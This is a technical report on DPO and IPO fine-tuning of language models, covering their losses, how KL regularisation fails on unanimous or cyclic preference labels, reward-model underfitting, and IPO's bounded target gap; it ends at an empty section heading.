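# DPO and IPO on deterministic and cyclic preference data: regularisation, training dynamics and response probabilities

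## Preference pairs, the reference model and the two losses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) fine-tune a language model on judgements that one response is better than another. Both start from a model that already writes usable responses and adjust it by gradient descent on a short loss function, computed over a fixed set of judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which was published at a conference in 2024. IPO was public before then, since *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* described it in 2023.

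The older way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO and IPO skip the scoring model and the reinforcement learning, which made preference training far easier for groups without large engineering teams. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models whose developers still used DPO or a mixture containing it, though Lambert thinks DPO is a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

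Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because, they argued, DPO's regularisation, which should keep the trained model near its starting point, stops working when one response is always preferred to the other. Assessing this argument requires some terms, most of them from RLHF.

### Pairs and the three distributions

To make a preference pair, a developer samples two responses to a prompt, x, from a language model and records which one a rater picks. The usual symbols are y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one, and the triple (x, y_w, y_l) is one row of the dataset. The row does not include how much better the winner was or how many other raters would have agreed. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), dataset builders commonly generate a few responses per prompt, then label either one pair or every pair among them. The rater can also be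 a language model, and Lambert writes that most modern DPO training uses labels from a strong one.

Three probability distributions matter here. The first is the language model in training, treated as a distribution over responses y to a prompt x. It is called the policy and written π(y|x). The model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. The notation below omits the prompt because the arguments apply to each prompt separately.

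The reference policy, πref, is the frozen model from which training starts. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it on examples of good responses.

The sampling distribution, μ, is the distribution from which the dataset's responses were drawn. In Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, μ and πref are the same because the reference model generates the responses that raters compare. They often differ when developers reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. If the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the winning responses to reduce the mismatch. Neither loss below contains μ explicitly, but μ determines which pairs appear in the data and how often.

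### What RLHF maximises

Let r(y) be a score, or reward, for response y. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖πref),

where E averages over responses that the policy itself writes. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖πref) = E[log(π(y)/πref(y))],

again averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would seldom write. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away.

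Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising the policy when it moves away from the reference model. First, the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that produces very different text may receive high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. Second, without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring response, losing the variety of the original model.

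The exact solution to the maximisation is the policy π(y) proportional to πref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). For any two responses y and y′, this policy multiplies the reference odds of y against y′ by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β). If the reward of y is higher by 1, its odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Even when β is small, as long as the rewards are finite, every response that has non-zero probability under the reference model keeps a non-zero probability.

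Raters supply choices and not rewards, so RLHF needs an assumption that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, though Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, trace it back to Zermelo in 1929. It sets the chance that y beats y′ at

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

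The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1.1 gives 75%, a lead of 3 gives 95% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. No finite lead gives 100%, which is the source of DPO's trouble with one-sided pairs. The formula uses only differences in score, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Chess ratings work the same way, which is why Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the rewards Elo scores.

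### The log-ratio gap and the losses

Both methods measure the policy's movement on a pair with one number, the log-ratio gap:

h(y, y′) = log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[πref(y)/πref(y′)].

The first term is the log odds between the two responses under the model being trained, and the second is the log odds under the reference model. For a training pair, h without arguments means h(y_w, y_l). Training starts at π = πref, so every gap starts at zero.

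Suppose the reference model gives the winner and the loser equal probability, odds of 1:1, and after some training the policy makes the winner three times as likely as the loser. The gap is then h = log 3 − log 1 ≈ 1.10. A pair whose odds move from 1:9 to 1:3 has the same gap, even though the policy still gives the loser three times the probability of the winner. The gap measures only how far the odds have moved from the reference odds.

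Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, write both losses in terms of this gap. For one pair they are

DPO: −log σ(βh)

IPO: (h − 1/(2τ))²

and training minimises the average over all pairs in the dataset. In DPO's loss, βh stands where the Bradley–Terry model has the difference in reward, so the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's recorded choice. IPO's loss is a squared distance between the gap and a fixed number, the target gap T = 1/(2τ), which a later section derives.

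The table gives both losses for the example pair. Its last column shows which way a gradient step on that pair alone would move the gap.

| Loss | At the start, h = 0 | At 3:1 odds, h ≈ 1.10 | Next step moves h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.640 | up |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.288 | up |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 (T = 5) | 25 | 15.2 | up |
| IPO, τ = 1 (T = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.358 | down |

Comparing a DPO entry with an IPO entry is meaningless because the losses have different scales, but comparing entries along a row is useful. With τ = 1, the IPO loss is higher at 3:1 than before training because the pair has overshot its target gap of 0.5, which corresponds to odds of about 1.65:1. Further training on this pair would bring the odds back down to that value. With τ = 0.1, the target corresponds to odds of about 148:1, so 3:1 is still far below it.

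The DPO loss, by contrast, falls with every increase in h, at either value of β, so on a pair with only one recorded outcome it never reaches a minimum. If a pair's recorded comparisons split three to one, the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.75, that is, where βh = log 3. With β = 1, this minimum is at odds of 3:1. With β = 0.1, h has to be ten times as large, which means odds of 3¹⁰:1, or 59,049:1. A larger β therefore holds the policy closer to the reference, provided that the data contain some disagreement.

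Papers use different symbols for the regularisation coefficients. This report uses β for DPO and τ for IPO, as Xu and colleagues do. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use τ for both, and also multiply IPO's loss by τ, which rescales it without moving the minimum. Lambert instead writes IPO's target as 1/(2β). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses β_reg as a general symbol for regularisation coefficients. In a description of an IPO run, "β = 0.1" usually means a target gap of 5. Equal values of β and τ do not give equal regularisation, because in the objectives behind the two losses, β weighs the KL penalty against rewards of any size, while τ weighs it against win rates, which lie between 0 and 1.

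### Deterministic preferences, and why datasets are full of them

The true preference p*(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a rater chosen at random from some population picks y over y′. The observed win rate is the share of recorded comparisons between y and y′ that y won. Here, a preference is deterministic when the same response won every recorded comparison, so the observed win rate is 0 or 1. This describes only the data, and raters in the population may still disagree about which response is better.

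Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a pair in which the true probability of preferring one response to the other is 0.8. Five independent raters would all agree about a third of the time, and three would all agree a little over half the time. With only one rater, the data are always unanimous, and one time in five the label favours the response that most people like less.

Most language-model preference datasets have only one label per comparison. Reddit TL;DR, a widely used set of comparisons between summaries, has one labeller for most comparisons. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison, which left them with 3,217 usable pairs from Reddit TL;DR. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for preference datasets that keep each rater's label and found few. One candidate, PRISM, has a single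 participant in each conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

Some developers pay for several raters per pair but keep only the majority vote, so a pair that split three to one gets the same label as a pair on which everyone agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority voting as the standard way to prepare such labels for training a reward model. They examined the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five), and counted the pairs on which raters disagreed about the better response, excluding those where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. They found such disagreement on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most of it came from matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt, on which reasonable people differ, rather than from careless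 raters.

In a typical dataset, the observed win rate for every pair is 0 or 1, whatever share of raters would prefer each response. It can fall between 0 and 1 only when the dataset records several raters' verdicts on the same pair as separate entries. OpenAI's CoVal does this, so Holliday and colleagues write DPO's objective with a count of the raters who preferred each response in a pair.

### Cyclic preferences

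Preferences are cyclic, or intransitive, when no ranking reproduces them, as when a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, since a's score would have to exceed b's, b's exceed c's, and c's exceed a's. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that if raters compare each pair among three responses once, only two kinds of dataset can result, apart from relabelling: a strict order, {a over b, b over c, a over c}, or a cycle, {a over b, b over c, c over a}. Of the eight possible sets of outcomes, six are orders and two are cycles. Every pair is deterministic in both kinds, so a dataset can be both deterministic and cyclic.

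A single rater can produce a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles to comparisons in which different qualities dominate. For example, a might beat b on accuracy, b might beat c on brevity, and c might beat a on tone. Pooling several people's preferences can also produce a cycle, even if each person is perfectly consistent. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' ratings of AI-generated graphics, treats an excess of majority cycles as a sign of factions with internally consistent but conflicting tastes. Three raters are enough to produce a cycle if their rankings, from best to worst, are a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three then prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If the first rater labels the pair (a, b), the second (b, c) and the third (c, a), the dataset contains a full cycle with one label per pair, even though every label matches its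 rater's ranking.

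## Why the KL penalty drops out of DPO when one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defined an objective called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO) to find out how relying on scores affects the KL penalty. It uses win probabilities directly and includes RLHF and DPO as special cases.

### The ΨPO objective and its solution

ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))] − τ · KL(π‖πref).

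The average runs over responses y sampled from the policy and opponents y′ sampled from the distribution μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function that converts a win probability into a payoff.

The opponents don't depend on the policy. Each response therefore has a fixed average payoff, g(y), which is the mean of Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) over opponents from μ. With g(y) in place of the reward, ΨPO is the RLHF objective, and its solution has the same form:

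π*(y) = πref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z,

where the constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives g(y) = τ log(π*(y)/πref(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this expression into the objective leaves

τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective.

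Dividing π*(y) by π*(y′) cancels Z, so at the optimum the log-ratio gap between two responses is

h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

A developer can make the gap between the trained policy and the reference policy as small as they like by raising τ if the difference in reward between the two responses is finite, but changing τ has no effect if that difference is infinite.

### RLHF and DPO as the logit case

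Now let Ψ be the logit function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which turns a probability into log odds. It is 0 at a win probability of 0.5, about 1.39 at 0.8 and about 4.6 at 0.99, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches 1.

The logit undoes the sigmoid. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the odds of y beating y′ are exp(r(y) − r(y′)), so Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents gives

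g(y) = r(y) − (the mean reward of responses from μ).

The subtracted mean is the same for every y, so it is absorbed into Z. The solution is therefore proportional to πref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), which is the RLHF solution with τ in place of β.

DPO reaches the same policy by writing the reward in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues solved the RLHF solution for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z, and substituted this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so log Z cancels, and the probability that y beats y′ becomes σ(βh(y, y′)), the quantity inside DPO's loss. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when σ(βh) equals the true win probability for every pair, which means βh equals the true difference in reward.

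Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that when the Bradley–Terry model holds, ΨPO with the logit, RLHF and DPO all have the same optimal policy. They can therefore study DPO through the ΨPO formula, where the effect of the logit is easy to see. Raising a win probability from 50% to 75% triples the odds, and so does raising it from 99% to about 99.7%. The objective rewards both improvements equally, although few people would care as much about the second.

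### A win probability of 1

Suppose y always beats y′, so p*(y ≻ y′) = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, r(y) − r(y′) must then be infinite. The optimal policy therefore gives y′ zero probability, whatever the KL coefficient and however much the reference model favoured y′.

The KL penalty is still in the objective, but it is too small to matter. Suppose y and y′ are the only two responses, and the reward for y is higher by R. A policy that produces y′ with probability ε gets εR less expected reward than one that always produces y. Always producing y incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/πref(y)), which does not depend on R. If the reference model gives each response a probability of one half and β = 10, this penalty is about 6.9. Once R passes 693, producing y′ even 1% of the time loses more reward than the entire penalty, and the same is true for any other positive ε once R is large enough. An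 infinite R therefore rules out every policy that ever produces y′.

The next table gives the loser's probability under the optimal policy, again with a reference model that treats the two responses equally.

| Win probability of y | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.999999 | about 10⁻⁶⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

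With β = 10, the policy stays fairly close to the reference even when the loser wins only one comparison in a million. If the loser never wins, β has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues correctly write that the regularisation weakens as preferences become more deterministic, but for a large β most of the weakening happens when the win rate is extremely close to 1. This matters in practice because win rates of exactly 1 are not rare.

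DPO's loss leads to the same result, since on a pair with one recorded outcome it keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. The loss contains no KL term because the penalty was used only in deriving it. β does affect the gap needed to reach a given loss. For example, a loss of 0.01 requires a gap of 46 when β = 0.1 but only 0.46 when β = 10. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) explain that β can slow training's approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where it ends. They proved this for any dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, assuming that the policy can set each response's probability freely.

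### How small samples produce unanimity

In the earlier example, where the true win probability is 0.8, n independent comparisons all agree with probability 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ. The 0.2ⁿ term is the probability that they all favour the less popular response.

| Comparisons | Unanimous, true rate 0.8 | Unanimous for the wrong response, true rate 0.8 | Unanimous, true rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
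| 3 | 52% | 0.8% | 86% |
| 10 | 11% | under 0.001% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | close to 0 | 36% |

Adding raters quickly reduces the risk of picking the wrong winner, but reduces the chance of a unanimous result much more slowly, especially when most people agree. At a true preference rate of 0.95, there is still more than a one in three chance that twenty labels on a pair will all agree, giving an observed win rate of 0 or 1.

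With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the correct policy for a true preference rate of 0.8 writes y 80% of the time. DPO's optimum can't match this policy with only three comparisons. If they split two to one, the optimum gives the majority response a probability of two thirds. If all three agree, which is slightly more likely, it gives the winning response probability 1. With a single comparison, the optimum always gives the winner probability 1, and one time in five this eliminates the response that most people prefer.

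Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, with 1,000 responses that raters like equally, so that every true win probability is one half. The reference model was uniform, so the correct policy was uniform too. They drew 1,000 comparisons at random and trained on them for 60 epochs (passes through the data). Each response appears in only two comparisons on average, so by chance nearly a quarter of the responses win all their comparisons and about as many lose all of theirs. DPO concentrated the policy on a few of these winners and pushed the probability of some losers down to about e⁻⁵⁷. Raising the regularisation coefficient barely helped DPO, but it brought IPO close to uniform. In a smaller version with 100 responses, both methods approached the correct policy as the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000, though IPO needed far fewer. DPO therefore fails here because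 it has too little data, but language-model datasets are similarly sparse, with only one label on most pairs.

### Why a separate reward model might help

RLHF learns from the same preference data, usually by training a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). On a unanimous pair, this loss also keeps falling as the difference in reward grows, so in theory RLHF should fail in the same way as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it often doesn't, because the reward model underfits. Training ends with finite rewards, even though an infinite difference in reward would fit the data best, so the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the IPO paper, also argues that DPO loses a source of regularisation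 by removing the learned reward.

Suppose reward model training stops when the winner's reward is 3 higher than the loser's, which gives a predicted win probability of 95%. If the reference odds are even, the RLHF solution has odds of about 20:1 when β = 1 and 1.35:1 when β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. A small β still gives extreme odds, about 10¹³:1 when β = 0.1, but these now result from the developer's choice of β.

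Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that regularising the reward matters. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's choices between short video clips. They averaged the predictions of several reward models and rescaled each model's rewards to a constant spread. They also penalised large weights, adjusting the penalty until the loss on held-out data was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss, and in some tasks they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted win probability at 95%.

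Only some of these measures solve the problem of unanimous pairs. The weight penalty and the rescaling keep rewards finite. The assumption about random answers caps the predicted probability but not the reward, because the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the difference in reward goes to infinity. The 2017 system was therefore protected, but mostly by measures its designers added deliberately, so other separately trained reward models may not be.

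### What Proposition 4 leaves of the argument

Proposition 4 of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues assumes that the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser, meaning that some finite set of rewards fits the data best. DPO then has the same optimal policy as RLHF with those rewards trained separately, even if the true preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof pairs each reward function r with its optimal RLHF policy, π_r. The DPO loss of π_r equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r, because βh for any pair of responses is the difference in their rewards. Conversely, any policy π that gives every response some probability is optimal for the reward β log(π(y)/πref(y)). If r minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, then π_r minimises the DPO loss, because any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a reward with a lower Bradley–Terry loss than r. Holliday and colleagues make the same point by showing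 that DPO's objective is the Bradley–Terry likelihood after a change of variables.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a 1957 result by Ford that a finite best reward exists exactly when the win graph is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten, and it is strongly connected if following the arrows can lead from any response to any other. With a single pair in which one response always wins, the only arrow runs from the winner to the loser, so no finite best reward exists.

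Thus, where the best reward is finite, a fully trained reward model gives RLHF no advantage over DPO. Where it is infinite, full training drives the learned reward to infinity too. Any extra protection from RLHF has to come from stopping short of the best fit or from changing the reward model's loss. The proof also suggests that DPO could stop short in the same way. A reward model that stops with a reward lead of 3 on a pair has the same loss on that pair as DPO at βh = 3, and produces the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy for DPO.

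This equivalence holds when both the rewards and the policy can take any values, which real networks can't. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) studied networks with limits in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the optimal policy. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. For limited data, they constructed a task in which only a few of many features affect the reward, and a reward model that exploits this needs far fewer samples than DPO. A difference between RLHF and DPO in an experiment is therefore weak evidence for the underfitting argument, because a separate reward model can help or hurt for reasons unrelated to unanimous pairs.

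### How dependable an underfitted reward is

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of a reward model that fails when training runs to completion. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third response has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it does, the fitted reward puts it infinitely far ahead of the best response, and a policy trained on this reward with RLHF ends up producing the third response, as it would with DPO.

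Brief training helps because, after one gradient step from equal rewards, the difference between two responses' rewards is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the example, the first response has hundreds of net wins and the third has at most 1, so one lucky comparison cannot reverse their order. This protection weakens as training continues.

Developers seem to rely on short training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that the reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. Zhu and colleagues found overfitting after one or two epochs in reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. One epoch is still a normal choice, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses it for its reward models.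 These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that reward models underfit. The models overfit if training continues, and their rewards stay moderate because developers stop it early.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) seems to contradict this, since its reward models had lost little accuracy on held-out pairs after five epochs. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. Multiplying all of a model's reward differences by ten would leave its accuracy unchanged but greatly weaken the KL penalty. The loss on held-out pairs would reveal such overconfidence, and Zhu and colleagues saw that loss get worse.

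A more direct test is to give DPO-style training the reward model it lacks. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model first, then trained the policy so that βh matched the difference in reward on each pair. Any reward model with finite outputs rules out the zero probabilities of DPO's optimum. On summarisation data deliberately skewed by length, their methods clearly beat DPO and IPO, particularly the versions that also guarded against errors in the reward model. On data without the skew, they performed about as well as DPO and IPO, which suggests that lacking a reward model is not a serious handicap for DPO on ordinary data. However, Fisch and colleagues used held-out data to choose β and select among the trained models, and this may have protected DPO from the worst of its overfitting.

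Fisch and colleagues warn that a finite reward can still be wrong. Underfitting limits the size of an error but doesn't change its direction. If the single label on a pair is wrong, an underfitted reward model may give the worse response a reward that is 3 higher rather than infinitely higher. The policy then still generates the better response, but less often than it should.

The KL penalty can also fail when rewards are finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and are no more useful than the reference model. Such a policy very occasionally writes a response with an enormous reward, which greatly raises the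 average, but the penalty stays small because the policy hardly ever departs from the reference. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, training with the KL penalty can still make the model more useful.

Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and most of the distributions looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring about RLHF, but they doubt that the errors are independent of usefulness, and later reward models may behave differently. They note that a bounded reward would prevent this failure. A bound also deals with pairs in which one response always wins, because the value of always winning is then finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues bounded the objective in IPO by replacing the logit with a Ψ that cannot exceed 1.

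## How IPO gives every pair a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replaced the logit with the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the payoff equals the win probability and a certain win is worth 1. Raising the win probability from 50% to 75% adds 0.25 to the payoff, while raising it from 99% to 99.7% adds only 0.007. Under the logit, the two improvements counted about equally.

With this Ψ, g(y) is the average win rate of y against opponents from μ. The objective is the average of g over the policy's own responses, minus τ · KL(π‖πref). The general solution still applies, so at the optimum

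h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ.

Both win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can be larger than 1/τ. The optimal policy therefore changes the reference odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is about 1.1 when τ = 10, 2.7 when τ = 1 and 22,000 when τ = 0.1.

### From the objective to a squared loss

A developer could maximise this objective with reinforcement learning, using g(y) as the reward, but would first have to estimate the average win rate of every response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues avoid both steps by treating the equation for h as a condition that the policy must meet. The odds between all pairs of responses fully determine a distribution, so only the optimal policy meets the condition for every pair. Squaring the error and averaging over responses y and y′, drawn independently from μ, gives the loss

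L(π) = E[(h(y, y′) − (g(y) − g(y′))/τ)²],

which is zero for the optimal policy and positive for any other.

This loss still contains the unknown win rates, whereas a typical dataset has one label per pair. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if y won the recorded comparison and 0 if it lost. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put this single outcome in place of the difference in win rates:

E[(h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²].

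The replacement can give the wrong average target for a pair in one order, but the errors cancel across both orders. Suppose y and y′ have the same average win rate and raters are evenly split between them. Then h(y, y′) should be 0, but I is 1 half the time, so the target I/τ averages 1/(2τ). The pair is equally likely to come up in the other order, where I/τ also averages 1/(2τ) but is the target for h(y′, y), which equals −h(y, y′). The two orders therefore pull h(y, y′) equally hard in opposite directions, and it settles at 0.

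By Proposition 3 of the IPO paper, the two losses differ only by a constant, for any preferences. If f(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)), then h(y, y′) = f(y) − f(y′). Expanding the squares gives the same h² term in both losses and terms that don't depend on the policy, which leaves only the product of h and its target to compare.

With the single outcome, the average of h · I is E[f(y) · I] − E[f(y′) · I]. For a fixed y, I averages g(y) over the opponents, and for a fixed y′ it averages 1 − g(y′). Both responses come from μ, so y′ can be renamed y, and the result is

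E[f(y) · (2g(y) − 1)].

With the win rates, the average of h · (g(y) − g(y′)) is 2E[f(y) · g(y)] − 2E[f(y)] · E[g(y)]. Two responses drawn in the same way are equally likely to win, so the mean of g is 1/2 and this simplifies to 2E[f(y) · g(y)] − E[f(y)], which is the same expression.

The proof relies on the identity function being linear and on the symmetry between y and y′. Labels of 0 or 1 average to the win probability q, so a single label gives an unbiased estimate of a linear payoff. This doesn't work for Ψ(q) = q², even though it is also bounded, because squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the squared labels still average to q instead of q².

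Proposition 3 also assumes that both responses are independent draws from μ. A developer who generates four responses and labels only the apparent best and worst breaks this assumption. Each pair still has a finite target, but the policy that minimises the loss may not match the average win rates.

### Where the factor of one half comes from

Each row of the dataset can enter the loss in two orders. With the winner first, the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (h − 1/τ)². With the loser first, the outcome is 0 and the gap only changes sign, so the squared error is h². The average of the two is

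½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant and the rest is the IPO loss, so the target gap T = 1/(2τ) is the midpoint between 1/τ and 0. Choosing one order at random for each row would give the same loss on average, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that using both orders reduces its variance. Always putting the winner first would double the target to 1/τ.

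*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the result in the opposite direction. The derivation starts from the squared loss with this target, weights every pair by how often μ produces it and how often each response wins, and sets the gradient to zero. The solution is again the policy proportional to πref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ). *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the squared loss to constrained training, where a second set of judgements records which response is more costly.

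### When the minimum is unique

Theorem 2 of the IPO paper assumes that μ and πref give non-zero probability to exactly the same responses. Among policies that also do so, the optimal policy is the only local or global minimum of the loss L.

To prove this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give each response its own logit, s(y), and set its probability proportional to exp(s(y)). The loss is then a quadratic function of the logits, and its curvature comes from the sum of μ(y)μ(y′)(s(y) − s(y′))² over all pairs. This sum is positive for every change to the logits except adding the same number to all of them, which doesn't affect the policy. The loss therefore has only one minimising policy. A language model can't adjust each response's logit separately, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a network will reach that policy.

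The condition on μ matters because if μ never produces some response that the reference model can write, the loss doesn't determine that response's probability, and infinitely many policies minimise the loss. Chen and colleagues also require the comparisons to connect all the responses, directly or through a chain of pairs. Unlike Ford's condition for a finite Bradley–Terry reward, this requirement doesn't depend on which response won each comparison, so a single pair with one recorded outcome is enough to give IPO a finite target.

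### Two responses and a certain winner

Suppose there are only two responses, y and y′, y always beats y′, and both πref and μ give each a probability of one half. An opponent drawn from μ is y′ half the time, in which case y wins, and y itself the other half, in which case the win probability is defined as one half. The average win rate of y is therefore 3/4, and that of y′ is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so the optimal gap is 1/(2τ), the same as the IPO loss's target for a single label. Since the reference odds are even, the optimal policy gives y probability σ(1/(2τ)).

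| Coefficient (τ for IPO, β for DPO) | Target gap T | Winner's probability, IPO | Winner's probability, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

The regularisation coefficient changes IPO's solution but not DPO's. But a finite target doesn't guarantee a policy close to the reference. At τ = 0.1, IPO's policy has a KL divergence of 0.65 from the reference, close to the 0.69 of a policy that always writes y.

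Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, show the same contrast more generally. When each prompt has one pair and one label, the policy that minimises DPO's loss doesn't depend on πref at any value of the coefficient. IPO's solution approaches πref as the coefficient grows, and approaches a policy that always writes the best response as the coefficient falls to zero. They attribute this to IPO's reward being bounded between 0 and 1. In their simulation with a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, IPO and DPO both converged to writing only the most popular response, which a policy matching the raters' preferences would write 60% of the time.

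### What a uniform target costs

IPO sets the same T for every row of the dataset. A response that wins by having one fewer typo gets the same target as one that wins by avoiding a dangerous error. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as classification in which IPO fits the same soft labels on every pair, σ(1/2) ≈ 0.62 for the winner and 0.38 for the loser.

This is a problem when the reference model is badly wrong. Suppose it favours the dangerous response by 1,000 to 1. With τ = 1, IPO's target leaves the odds at about 607 to 1, and even with τ = 0.1 they are about 7 to 1. DPO would keep reducing them as long as training continued. A developer who wants IPO to correct this pair has to lower τ, which also raises the target for the pairs that differ by a typo.

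The target also limits how much a pair can improve through training on other pairs. All pairs share the network's weights, so training on some pairs changes the gap on others. If this raises a pair's gap above T, the next step on that pair makes the better response less likely relative to the worse one. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a pair trained in isolation, IPO's gap converges to T from above as well as from below. A loss that was flat above T would avoid this reversal, but Proposition 3 requires the full square, so the minimum would no longer be guaranteed to match the KL-regularised objective.

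The pull towards T grows without limit in proportion to the distance from it, and Hu and colleagues warn that this can destabilise training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) notes that the slope of the loss at h = 0 is −1/τ. Lowering τ therefore moves the target further away and makes the first updates larger. The extra factor of τ in the IPO paper's version of the loss makes the starting slope −1 at every τ.

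### Is the uniform target a fault?

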